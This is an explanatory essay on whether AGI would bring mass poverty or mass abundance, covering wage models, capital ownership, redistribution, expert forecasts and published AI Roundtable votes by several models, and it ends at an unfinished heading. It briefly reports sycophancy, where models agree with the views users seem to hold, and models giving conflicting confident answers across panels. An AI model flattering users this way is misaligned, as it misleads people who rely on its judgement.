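# Can AI systems reason about whether AGI brings mass poverty or mass abundance, and how persuasive are their arguments?

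## What is being asked, and why is it hard to check an answer?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable mental work at least as well as people can. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how it would affect living standards. Some expect most people to end up poor because machines would do the work that now earns people a living. Others expect most people to end up rich because those machines would produce goods and services on an unprecedented scale. People also ask language models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, which usually reply with a fluent, confident essay.

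Suppose a reader asks a model to explain why AGI will bring mass poverty, and finds its essay convincing. The essay might follow an argument in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) that AI labour floods the market and pushes wages below subsistence, even in an economy growing by 25% a year. The reader then asks the same model why AGI will bring mass abundance, and finds that essay convincing too. The second essay describes explosive growth and new kinds of work, which is roughly one of the optimistic positions in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

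Something similar happened to Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped build GPT. The newsletter writer ruben reports in *i love to be right* that Karpathy spent four hours polishing a blog post with a model and felt good about the result, then asked the model to argue the opposite and ended up believing that instead. This is a second-hand anecdote about one post, so it can't show how often such reversals happen. Still, Karpathy understands these systems about as well as anyone, and that did little to stop the model from swaying him.

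### What would count as poverty or abundance

Mass poverty means that most people's real consumption falls well below today's level, and mass abundance means that it rises far above it. Real consumption is the goods and services people get, adjusted for price changes. Both definitions are absolute, so they don't measure relative poverty, which means having far less than the people around you and can affect someone whose consumption has doubled.

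*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a model from the AI company Anthropic of the US economy in 2030 under three sets of assumptions about AI. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. GDP then reaches $44.4 trillion, 32% more than without AI, according to Anthropic's plain-language companion piece, *What will our economic future look like?* Meanwhile, the labour share (the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital and land) drops from 60% to 45%.

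Multiplied out, these figures imply that workers as a group earn about $20 trillion with or without AI. Nearly all of the gain, almost $11 trillion, goes to owners. Pay in cognitive jobs is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, and pay in all other jobs is 34% higher. On the absolute definitions, this is neither mass poverty nor mass abundance. But a skilled writer could argue for either without misstating any number, using office workers' pay and the shrinking labour share to argue for poverty, or the 32% figure and electricians' wages to argue for abundance.

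The answer also depends on which years are considered. In the standard long-run models that Korinek and colleagues describe, firms can always build more machines, so capital keeps earning its usual return and the gains from higher productivity go to wages. In the years to 2030, the supply of capital adjusts more slowly, and owners of capital keep part of the gains. Their own model stops at 2030, largely because it leaves out advances in robotics. An essay predicting hardship in the transition and one predicting riches a generation later could therefore both be right.

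Writers don't even agree on what "AGI" means. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND with prose mostly generated by language models, collects several definitions. The report's own definition covers most economically valuable work, not just mental work. A stricter one requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another term, "transformative AI", means AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so its definition includes a huge economic effect before anyone has argued for one.

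Sarma and colleagues also distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when it measurably affects society. They point out that an AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct.

### Three kinds of claim in one question

Essays on AGI and living standards tend to mix claims about facts, about how an unfamiliar economy would work, and about what is worth wanting, and each kind has to be assessed differently.

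A question is resolvable if a stated date and rule will settle it. One example is what the US unemployment rate will be in 2030. Forecasters can commit to a number in advance, then use the official statistics to find out how far off they were. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that the Anthropic model gives 4.6% under "substantial" change and nearly 12% in the extreme case. By 2031, anyone will be able to see which figure was closer.

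Writers can also appear to meet this test without meeting it. *AI, work and the next downturn* (2026), from the personal website AI, Work and the Economy, includes an assessment dated 7 October 2026, in which Claude writes that the evidence to about 2030–32 "is consistent with" a slow shift of income from wages to owners of capital and sites. The labour share is measurable and the date is near, but evidence can be consistent with many outcomes, and nobody could show the claim to be wrong without a size for the shift or a probability.

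Claims about wages in a world where AI does all mental work are conditional, because they concern what would follow from something that has not happened yet. The best evidence on what experts think comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey of economists, AI specialists, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Respondents first gave unconditional forecasts for 2030 and 2050, then forecast the same quantities assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, which is close to AGI with capable robots added.

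The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Their median forecast for unemployment under that scenario was 6%. This forecast is less resolvable than it looks, because the 2030 statistics can test it only if the rapid scenario happens, which the economists thought unlikely.

They were also very unsure about that world. Their 80% interval for annual GDP growth in 2050, the range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true figure, ran from 1% to 7%. An economy takes about 70 years to double at 1% growth and about ten years at 7%.

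The arrival of AGI might not settle this disagreement. When Karger and colleagues asked experts to forecast the economy with the AI scenario held fixed, most of the experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes remained. It came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI does to an economy, and much less from different beliefs about how soon it comes. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) instead attributes the spread of published estimates largely to the fact that AI researchers expect AGI and most economists do not. If that were the full explanation, the two groups would converge once AGI existed. The survey is better evidence of what experts now think, but the published literature has more extreme authors and may divide along other lines.

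Finally, the answer depends on value judgements. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected the richest 10% of Americans to hold 80% of national wealth by 2050, in an economy a quarter larger than the one they forecast without assuming that scenario. People who agree on every number can still disagree about whether this is abundance, because some look at the size of the economy and others at who owns it. Some respondents also doubted that US GDP would still be a relevant measure in a world that had changed so much.

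Disagreement over policy also partly reflects differing values, although their effect is hard to isolate. In the same survey, 57.1% of the public but only 13.7% of economists supported a job guarantee. Some of that gap may come from differences in what people want from an economy, and some from different forecasts of what a guarantee would do.

### Why no answer key exists

No economy has yet run for a generation on machines that do most mental work, so nobody can check an answer against what happened. Sarma and colleagues note that experts also have no track record of AGI predictions that came true or failed. The question also involves value judgements, which more data would not settle.

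*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "conceptual question" for the extreme case of this difficulty, where there is no accessible true answer and no widely accepted method for finding one, but people can still make progress by weighing arguments. Whether humans have free will is a standard example, while whether a certain chemical causes cancer is not, because researchers know roughly what study to run. Some parts of the AGI question will be resolved in time. Its value judgements are entirely conceptual, and its conditional claims are much like conceptual ones until their conditions are met.

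The lack of an answer key affects how models learn as well as how people grade them. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, which includes good and bad arguments. They then adjust it so that its answers earn higher ratings from people or pass automatic checks more often, such as running a program to see whether it works.

Automatic checks can track whether answers in code and mathematics are right. Cooper and colleagues say these are the fields where models that reason at length before answering have improved fastest. Nobody can build such a check for an essay on AGI and poverty, so ratings of these essays reflect what the raters approve of. One known result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the view its user seems to hold. Cooper and colleagues warn that a more capable model can end up with worse judgement if its developers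 train it more heavily to please people. They also worry, more speculatively, that safety training might make models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas.

On 12 November 2026, Dagon asked on the forum LessWrong, in *Are Frontier Reasoning Models useful on hard-to-verify problems?*, whether anyone had devoted serious resources to philosophical or social questions using very powerful models. Dagon had found models helpful for such work but had seen nothing like the leaps in mathematics and coding.

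### Sound, true and persuasive

An essay can be persuasive, well argued or correct without being the other two, though a reader it convinces may assume it is all three.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Cooper and colleagues use an example with characters from P. G. Wodehouse: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. This argument is valid, but it is unsound if any of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is false. Even then, its conclusion could be true, because Bertie might have a duty to marry Madeline for some other reason.

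In the dataset, this argument is an attempt to derive an "ought" from plain facts. Two of the critiques show how little a critique's persuasiveness has to do with its other qualities. The conclusion of both is that the attempt fails. In one, the reason given is that the first premise already contains an "ought". That premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, so the objection is mistaken, though it sounds right. Three expert raters gave this critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1 overall. In the other, the hidden "ought" is in the second premise, since calling all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs true means, among other things, that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. It scored between 0.95 and 1. Cooper and colleagues had the model Opus 4 judge the weak critique, and it rated the critique's strength at 0.9.

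Arguments about AGI are rarely strict deductions, so "sound" is used more broadly here to mean that the premises are true and give real support to the conclusion. The same distinctions still apply. The argument "Earlier technologies created new jobs, so AGI will too" may have a true conclusion, but its premise supports that conclusion only if AGI resembles earlier technologies in the relevant way, which is the point in dispute. If the conclusions of two essays contradict each other, at most one is true, however many readers each essay persuades.

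### What researchers measure instead

Researchers have no known correct answer to check against, so they use proxies. Each proxy captures part of what a reader would like to know about an AI-written answer on AGI, and applying its results to the AGI question is an inference.

Forecasting is the closest thing to a proper test. A model gives probabilities for events that will soon either happen or not, and researchers wait to see which do. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% scores 0.25. Researchers also look at calibration, which is how well the stated probabilities match how often events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events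 a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them happen.

Skill at forecasting next month's events may not transfer to forecasting a transformed economy. Sarma and colleagues see a sign of this in a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI risks after months of structured debate.

Expert ratings, like those in the Aunt Dahlia example, assess the reasoning more directly. Cooper and colleagues argue that people can often agree on the quality of an argument while disagreeing about its conclusion. For example, it is hard to say whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory, but much easier to say that an objection about infinite populations does not apply to a version of the theory restricted to finite ones. Their dataset applies this principle to 951 critiques, rated on qualities such as how central the attacked point is and how well the attack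 succeeds. The ratings are still somewhat subjective, and Emery Cooper alone supplied 946 of the 1,458.

We can check whether a model's answers are consistent without knowing the right answer. If a model puts the chance of mass abundance at 70%, and in a fresh conversation puts the chance of mass poverty at 60%, at least one answer is wrong, because the two outcomes exclude each other. Consistent answers can still be mistaken. Human forecasts can be inconsistent too. In a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues read the later milestone as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain part of the 69-year gap. But different framings of a single definition still moved estimates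 by ten to fifteen years.

The remaining stand-in is an argument's effect on readers. Researchers divide people at random, show some of them an argument, and compare their attitudes with those of a control group that did not see it. The difference is the persuasive effect. Suppose readers of the poverty essay rate their agreement with "AGI will make most people poor" at 55 out of 100 on average, and the control group rates it at 50. The effect is then five points. Whether that is a lot depends on how much people's answers vary to begin with. The standard deviation measures this variation, and is roughly the typical distance of an answer from the average. If it is 25 points, the essay has moved its readers by 0.2 standard deviations. Some studies report only points and others only standard deviations, and readers can convert between them only if they know the standard deviation of the original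 answers.

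## What decides whether AGI makes most people poor or rich?

We can't mark an essay on AGI and living standards against a known answer, but we can check whether it covers the economics that any answer depends on. The writer has to work out what people would earn once machines can do their work, and what those earnings would buy. The writer also has to take a position on how fully AI replaces labour, what stays scarce, who owns the machines, whether governments redistribute, and whether people keep political power when nobody needs their work. A writer can easily conclude that AGI brings mass poverty, or mass abundance, by assuming an answer to one of these questions without saying so.

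### Why a cheap machine caps the wage

Suppose an employer pays a bookkeeper $30 an hour, and an AI system becomes able to do an hour of the same bookkeeping for $2 of computing. The employer now has no reason to pay a person more than $2, and neither do other employers, because they can rent the system too. The cost of the AI therefore caps the wage for bookkeeping. It doesn't cap the wage for other work, so the bookkeeper's best option is to find work that AI does badly or at greater expense. If AI can do every kind of work, her wage is capped at the cost of replacing her in whichever job she can do that is most expensive to automate.

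The Yale economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, turns this into a formula. In the long run, people whose work AI also does earn

wage = A × CEU

where CEU ("compute-equivalent units") is the computing power needed to replicate the most demanding work their skill allows, and A is the value of what one more unit of computing power produces. If replacing an hour of bookkeeping takes 1,000 units, and each unit could otherwise produce a fifth of a cent's worth of goods, the bookkeeper earns $2. Her wage doesn't fall to zero, because the computing power has other uses and she frees it for them by doing the work herself.

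Whether $2 is a bad wage depends on prices. Say she buys a standard basket of goods that costs $20 today, including $8 for housing and energy. If AI makes everything in the basket 95% cheaper, the basket costs $1. If housing and energy keep their old prices and only the rest gets 95% cheaper, it costs $8.60.

| | Hourly wage | Price of basket | Baskets per hour | Work needed for one basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
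| Before AGI | $30 | $20 | 1.5 | 40 minutes |
| All prices fall by 95% | $2 | $1 | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Housing and energy prices don't fall | $2 | $8.60 | 0.23 | 4 hours 18 minutes |

Her wage drops by 93% in both AGI cases, but in one she can buy a third more than before, and in the other about 85% less. The good outcome is fragile. At $2 an hour, she comes out ahead only if the basket costs less than $1.33, and it will cost more than that if even 2% of the original basket keeps its old price. She could adapt by moving to a smaller flat, and she needs less of the basket if she owns her home. Still, what she can buy depends on her wage relative to prices, so an argument that only says wages will collapse, or only that AI will make everything nearly free, is incomplete.

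### How fully AI replaces labour

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, define AGI as AI that can do all tasks that people can do, which is stricter than the definition used here. In their model, machines automate tasks from the simplest to the most complex, and wages depend on how fast this happens relative to the accumulation of capital. If automation is slow enough, there is always enough work left for people, and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit to how complex a task people can do, and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall well before that point if automation outpaces investment so much that labour becomes too abundant.

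In the Anthropic model of the US economy in 2030, whether wages rise or fall can depend on how investors respond to higher returns. Korinek and colleagues reran the model's extreme scenario several times with equally capable AI, changing only how strongly the supply of capital responds when the return on it rises. With a weak response (an elasticity of 1), the average wage ends up 9.2% lower than it would have been without AI. With the response they think most reasonable (an elasticity of 3), it ends up 9.7% higher, and if investors supply any amount of capital at the usual return, it ends up 30.1% higher. They chose 3 because much of the capital is computing equipment, which investors can finance on a world market and build within a year or two, but they had no measurement to base it on.

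Another part of the dispute is whether automation creates new work. Korinek and colleagues cite an estimate by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that new tasks for American workers roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, and ran at about half that rate from 1987 to 2017. The modest Anthropic scenario keeps the one-half rate, while the extreme scenario assumes no new tasks at all. The popular argument that earlier technologies created new jobs is therefore about what this rate will be. History supports a rate well above zero for machines that couldn't do the new jobs themselves. AGI could do most of the new mental jobs, which is a good reason not to extrapolate.

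Short of full automation, workers' pay also depends on which part of a job AI takes over. Korinek and colleagues summarise work by David Autor and Neil Thompson in which automating an occupation's inexpert tasks raises pay for the remaining work, while automating its expert tasks lowers it. A bookkeeper whose software handles data entry can spend her day on difficult accounts. If the software handles those accounts instead and leaves her the data entry, many more people can do her job. Two equally capable AI systems could therefore have opposite effects on the same worker's pay.

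### What stays scarce

Restrepo calls work a "bottleneck" if output can't keep growing unless the amount of that work also grows or its price rises without limit. Producing energy, feeding people and doing science are plausible examples. Other work is "supplementary", meaning the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed. Crafts, hospitality and live performance may be examples.

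Restrepo assumes that AI can do any work with a finite amount of computing power, so people can't keep a bottleneck to themselves indefinitely. If AI did everything except approve new drugs, the price of approving drugs would rise until it was worth automating that too. Machines therefore end up doing at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. Once they do, output grows with computing power, wages level off, and the labour share tends to zero. Only supplementary work may be left to people alone, and it pays less than automating it would cost, since otherwise someone would automate it.

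This argument depends heavily on the assumption of a finite cost. Restrepo defends it even for therapy, on the grounds that enough computing power can make up for a missing human touch. But no amount of computing power gets around a law that only a person may approve a drug. The long run may also take a very long time to arrive. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that all the computers in the economy could perform about 10^21, which is equivalent to between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. The computing estimate dates from 2023 and comparisons with brains are crude, but total computing power would need to grow enormously before human work became a negligible share of the total.

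Anthropic assumes in its model that physical work is a bottleneck. AI speeds up designing and permitting buildings but can't build them, so Anthropic expects more construction projects and higher pay for construction workers. Most of the benefit to workers in the extreme scenario comes from this bottleneck, and capable robots would undo much of it.

The supply of land is harder to increase than the supply of either kind of work. Korinek and Suh find that scarce inputs that can't be reproduced may make wages fall further. The bookkeeper faces this problem when wages fall but the price of housing doesn't.

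### Who owns the capital

Nearly all of the gain in Anthropic's extreme scenario goes to owners of capital. To see how much of it a tax could redistribute, suppose that without AI the economy would produce 100 in 2030, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners. With AI it produces 132.4. Workers get 45.2% of that, or 59.8, which is almost what they would have had anyway, while owners get 72.6, about 81% more than without AI.

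The effect on a family depends on what it owns. A family that got 60% of its income from work and 40% from capital, like the economy as a whole, would be roughly a third richer. An office worker with no investments would be poorer than without AI, even if she kept her job.

Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore the incomes of workers in cognitive jobs to what they would have been without AI. In the economy of 132.4, that transfer is 11.9. A 16% tax on capital income would fund it and still leave owners with 60.7, about 50% more than the 40 they would have had without AI. In dollars, the transfer is about $4 trillion a year, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined. If the government instead took an extra 10% of capital income and shared it equally, it could pay each of about 340 million Americans around $7,000 a year.

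This arithmetic assumes the capital already exists. A heavy tax would discourage some investment, and firms might leave a country that acted alone. Less investment would hurt workers too, since wages in the same model are lower when capital arrives slowly. The politics may be harder than the economics. Korinek and colleagues say that transfers on this scale in response to technological change have no precedent, and that the regions that lost jobs to Chinese imports were mostly not compensated.

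All of this describes a scenario, not a forecast. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their three scenarios, and some economists who reviewed the work told Anthropic that the extreme scenario is better read as a thought experiment. Peter McCrory, who co-wrote the work, told Axios that none of the outcomes is predetermined and that part of the point is to plan for them.

Some of the figures also depend on how quickly wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, if pay in cognitive jobs is fully flexible, it falls 42% below where it would have been without AI, and 2.6% of cognitive workers are unemployed. If pay is very rigid, it ends up 2.8% above that level, but unemployment among these workers reaches 24%.

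The model's most important omission may be demand. People who lose their jobs spend less, which can cause other people to lose theirs. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that the model calculates output from what the economy can produce, without accounting for who can afford to buy it. This makes the extreme scenario too optimistic about how workers fare during the transition. Other omissions may make the model too pessimistic for workers. For example, Korinek and colleagues leave out productivity gains in work that machines already did before 2024, which could help to sustain the labour share.

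### Whether governments redistribute

High growth makes redistribution easier to afford. In the extreme scenario, GDP grows more than seven times as fast as it does now. Anthropic's Jack Clark told NPR that governments would then have options that are unimaginable today (*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact*, 2026). But a government that relies on taxing wages would collect a shrinking share of the economy just as more people needed help. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) therefore considers changing how capital is taxed and who owns it.

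Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, arrange the main proposals by how much control each would give people over the machines that produce the income. Under a universal basic income, the government taxes the economy and pays everyone cash, so citizens can influence the machines' owners only by voting. A sovereign wealth fund makes the government a shareholder, so it can vote on company policy and collect dividends even if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives shares directly to citizens. As an extreme case, Trammell and Ho also imagine giving each citizen some equipment and a switch to turn it off. Restrepo also mentions treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns.

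In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Google DeepMind economists Jacobs and Imas (2026) compare eleven policies on welfare, feasibility and how well each would last across different scenarios. A separate Google DeepMind paper with the same title covers 24 policies and recommends a strategy built around a negative income tax, under which the tax office pays people whose income is below some threshold. That paper evaluates policies with an automated, multi-agent method, so its recommendation comes partly from a machine, and there is no known correct answer to check it against.

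Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* favours expanded unemployment insurance for a serious but limited shock. Anthropic says it is less sure how to respond to unprecedented unemployment, but suggests new taxes, with money that could be distributed through basic income, sovereign wealth models or equity sharing. AI companies have an obvious interest in which policies governments choose, since some would tax those companies or take part of their equity.

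### Whether people keep political power

A basic income lasts only as long as those in power are willing to pay it. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that later became part of the series *The Intelligence Curse* by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, gives a reason to doubt that they will stay willing. States and companies now need workers, so they have an incentive to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. AI that replaces labour weakens this incentive and makes those who already hold power more effective and harder to remove. The concern extends beyond inequality between rich and poor, because society as a whole would depend less on people and more on factories and data centres.

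Trammell and Ho give a historical version of this argument. Democracy and the welfare state spread after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because industry needed literate workers in cities, who could organise and strike. If that is why ordinary people gained power, they may lose it when strikes no longer hurt anyone.

But Trammell and Ho also think this may be too fatalistic. Every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. These transfers could, in their view, continue indefinitely, because wealthy taxpayers who want the system to survive can keep punishing those who cheat it.

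The elderly are an imperfect comparison, though, because they used to work, they have children who still do, and nearly every taxpayer expects to join them. People whose work AGI had made unnecessary would depend on machine owners who might never expect to be in their position. But they would start with votes, courts and existing entitlements, and someone would have to take these away. Neither argument estimates how likely these people are to lose power, and it is hard to see how anyone could produce a good estimate.

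### The best case for each answer

In the strongest argument that AGI will bring mass poverty, most people become poor even though machines can do all work. Data centres and their owners outbid ordinary people for land and energy, so wages buy less housing and heating than they do now, even though manufactured goods are almost free. A small group owns nearly all the capital, and most people depend on transfers until, after some years, the people who pay for them stop. Korinek and Suh derive the wage part of this argument under certain conditions, and the *Intelligence Curse* series supplies the political part. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) also notes that in some economists' models, output doubles while wages collapse.

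The argument that AGI will cause mass poverty assumes that wages will fail to support most people and that redistribution will fail too. If the economy became ten times as large with the same population, a tenth of its output would be enough to give everyone today's average income. The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim that redistribution will fail, which has the least evidence behind it.

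AI could also do less dramatic harm if it raises productivity only moderately. Korinek and colleagues describe a case in which such AI mostly replaces people instead of helping them, creates no new tasks, and arrives when capital is hard to expand. GDP is 7.2% higher than it would be without AI, but total labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of that no-AI GDP. Restoring the incomes of cognitive workers would take 84% of the GDP gain. There would be far less to share than in the extreme scenario, though the result would not be mass poverty.

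Restrepo's argument for abundance doesn't rely on anyone's generosity. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a town without AI, they would produce what people produced before AGI. The rest of the economy would lose what they had been adding to it, which in a competitive market equals their wages. If the town produced more than this, the move would raise total output, and an efficient economy would already have made it. So their wages in the AGI economy must be at least as high as what they would produce in the town. Total wages therefore can't end up below their old level, and the income from computing power comes on top. The optimistic commentary *Thinking machines won't need us* accordingly describes the prospect as possibly "a surprisingly bright one".

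The argument is clever but less reassuring than it first appears. It concerns total wages, so some people can lose heavily while others gain. It also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. A real town would need land and energy, and would have to pay as much for them as the AI companies do. Restrepo concedes this but expects AGI to expand the supply of both. Restrepo also argues that wages plus income from land would rise in any case because "we own these other factors just as we own labor", but tenants who own no land would not receive that income.

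The starting point also matters, because the old economy in Restrepo's model has no computing power. Computers and other machines make today's workers more productive, so today's wages may be above the minimum that the argument guarantees. This may explain much of the apparent conflict with Korinek and Suh. In Restrepo's model, the wage for a skill can also drop suddenly when AI takes over the last task that only people with that skill could do. Wages could collapse from a peak and still end up higher than they were before computers existed.

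Most economists seem to expect neither extreme. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median respondent in every group, including economists, forecast annual GDP growth of 2.5%, even though they also expected AI to improve substantially by 2030. Governments and private forecasters typically project 2.0% for the medium run. Published estimates of AI's effect are mostly modest too. Korinek and colleagues place Acemoglu's estimate slightly below their modest scenario, in which AI makes GDP 1.6% higher by 2030, and place 2023 forecasts from banks and consultancies closer to their middle scenario, in which AI makes it 8.3% higher.

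The economists in the survey thought rapid AI progress unlikely, so their main forecasts mostly describe a world without AGI. Their forecast of fairly low unemployment in the rapid scenario is better evidence that they think an economy could absorb something like AGI, at least at first. People often expect slow change because businesses take time to adopt new technology. Korinek and colleagues cite survey data from late 2025 in which 18% of US firms used AI, and assume that by mid-2026 firms were using it for only about a tenth of the work it could help with.

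The labour market so far fits this view. McCrory wrote in July that he saw no significant effect of AI on it, according to Fortune (2026). Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and it had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude. However, Anthropic's June framework cites evidence that entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI have seen weaker employment growth. These findings can both be true because a firm can stop hiring graduates without laying anyone off.

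The small economic effects of AI so far can't yet tell us much about which scenario we are in. Korinek and colleagues point out that their scenarios hardly differ before 2027, so we would see small effects now whether AI's impact was going to stay modest or the extreme scenario was just beginning. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, suggest one reason why change might then come abruptly. Companies are made of people who work together, so the economy may not change much until AI agents become good at coordinating with one another, which Imas says most benchmarks don't track. Imas also expects the effects to appear in wages before they appear in employment. If so, a low unemployment rate wouldn't show that workers are unaffected.

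## What do AI systems answer, and does rewording change it?

Several published transcripts show how leading models answer almost exactly this question. They come from the AI Roundtable, a free tool from the startup Opper. The launch post, *AI Roundtable*, explains that the user writes both the question and the possible answers, and each model votes for one answer and gives its reasons. Opper's *About the AI Roundtable* describes two modes. In a poll, every model answers alone. A debate starts the same way, but if the models disagree, each one then sees the others' names, votes and reasoning and can change its vote.

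These are a vendor's demonstrations, not a study. Each panel had six models released by early 2026, which newer ones have since overtaken, and Opper published only one run of each panel. The tool's maker tested an earlier question, whether to walk or drive to a car wash, more carefully. Wunderlich's *About the AI Roundtable* describes putting that question to 53 models ten times each because people were getting different results.

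### What the models predicted for workers

In the first prompt, AGI has arrived, machines do both office and manual work, and people have nothing left to contribute economically. The question is "what do you think it will happen with most day-to-day working people", meaning people with "little to no equity".

In the poll, five of the six models chose "Survival UBI and nothing more" (UBI is universal basic income), and Claude Opus 4.6 chose "Extreme poverty and inequality". The models' independent answers split the same way at the start of a debate on the same question, which is the only repeat available. Claude then switched after reading the other models' arguments, making the vote unanimous. Its stated reason was that extreme poverty breeds disorder, so owners of AI would pay for a minimal safety net to protect themselves.

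A user, possibly the same one, added "What happens in the long term?" and asked about the state of things after the transition. This time only three models initially chose survival UBI. Four of the six changed their independent answers from the poll: Claude moved up to survival UBI, Grok 4.1 Fast chose generous UBI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 chose a change of economic system. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because the long run can differ from the transition, and Claude's poll answer was explicitly about the near and medium term. Grok and Gemini switched to survival UBI after reading the other models' answers. Kimi did not, although the automatic summary under the transcript reads "All models agreed on E after discussion".

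| Panel | Options, in the order given | Final vote |
|---|---|---|
| Working people, long term | Extermination by the elites; 2 tier economy with and without AI; Extreme poverty and inequality; Generous UBI and extreme taxes; Survival UBI and nothing more; Economic system change (future-comunism); AI gets outlawed before that; Civil War | Survival UBI 5, system change 1 |
| A decision for the whole world | Private AGI capital funds most incomes; Human labor remains most people's livelihood; Private AGI is taxed for mass transfers; Socially owned AGI pays universal dividends; State controls AGI and allocates output; AGI deployment stays limited and peripheral | Universal dividends 6 |
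| Good or evil | It'll be good; It's a mistake; It'll be meh | Good 6 |
| AI in this century | AGI and bright/utopian future; AGI and neutral/ambiguous future; AGI and catastrophe/dystopia; AI development doesn't reach AGI | Neutral/ambiguous 6 |

A vote for survival UBI is not quite a prediction of mass poverty. Claude's answer described the result as "not prosperity, not misery", and GPT-5.4's included housing and healthcare in the package. That would be a large loss for a typical German worker but might be a gain for some of the world's poorest people. None of the models' answers specified how much people could consume. The options were also skewed towards pessimism. The most optimistic one that kept the present economic system included "extreme taxes", and no option had most people simply getting richer.

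### Predicting and choosing

The second panel in the table had the same models as the first, except that GPT-5 replaced GPT-5.4. The models had to make a decision instead of a forecast. Their prompt included the line "You can decide anything you want" and a promise that the result of a majority vote "will be adopted globally". All six chose "Socially owned AGI pays universal dividends" in the first round.

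Expecting survival UBI is compatible with choosing universal dividends, just as a voter can expect one party to win and want the other to. Several models rejected taxing private AGI because its owners would lobby against the taxes and erode them, and they expected a stingy UBI for roughly the same reason.

The other two panels are harder to reconcile. All six models ended up answering "It'll be good" when asked "Is AGI more likely to be a force for massive good or evil?", after GLM 5 switched from "It'll be meh". The list had no option for evil. The same six all chose a neutral or ambiguous future when asked for the "most likely result of AI development in this century". Both answers could be right, because good can be more likely than evil while a mixed result is more likely than either. But some of the models used the same history to support both answers. Gemini cited the internet in the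 first panel as a technology whose mixed effects added up to massive good, and in the second as one that left the world neutral or ambiguous.

Gemini's answer about workers conflicts more clearly with its optimism. It predicted a "stable, dystopian equilibrium" in which most people lose their political leverage and any chance of advancement, but in the good-or-evil panel it expected a massive net gain for human flourishing. These answers could be reconciled if Gemini thought AGI probably won't make workers unnecessary, but in the dividends panel it wrote that AGI would permanently sever the link between work and survival. Someone who read only one of these transcripts would see a confident view and no sign that Gemini had answered differently elsewhere.

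### What the arguments leave out

The prompt about workers assumes that people have no economic value. That settles how fully AI replaces labour, which is the first of the deciding economic assumptions. None of the models objected, so they didn't consider wages. But people can still earn something even when machines can do every job, and what those wages buy depends on prices.

The models did better on scarcity. Claude and Gemini pointed out that land stays scarce even if AI makes production nearly free, which counters Kimi's claim that abundance would make money and ownership pointless. But no model mentioned that whether a given UBI payment provides survival or comfort depends largely on what happens to rents.

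Most of the argument was about redistribution and political power, which was sensible because the case for mass poverty depends mainly on redistribution failing. The models argued that workers without bargaining power get just enough to prevent a revolt. Claude and Gemini then added that AI surveillance would make organised revolt nearly impossible, which undermines the first claim. If the owners of AI have nothing to fear from a revolt, they have no reason to pay people not to start one, and the argument leads to the extreme poverty that the panel rejected. None of the other models pointed this out, and Gemini gave the surveillance argument as its reason for switching.

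The models also treated "elites" as one group that decides everything. None discussed the elderly, who receive large transfers without threatening to riot, or considered a UBI that grows with the economy. One of the remedies for inequality in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) is a basic income tied to capital income and paid for by taxing capital. Even if such a payment started at survival level, it would rise above that level as long as capital income kept growing.

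In the dividends panel, the models explained why public ownership might outlast taxes, and Claude cited Alaska's and Norway's public funds as precedents. They didn't explain how the public would acquire the AI companies, what the current owners would get, or whether anyone would keep investing. The promise of global adoption meant they didn't have to address companies moving abroad.

### How much agreement between models is worth

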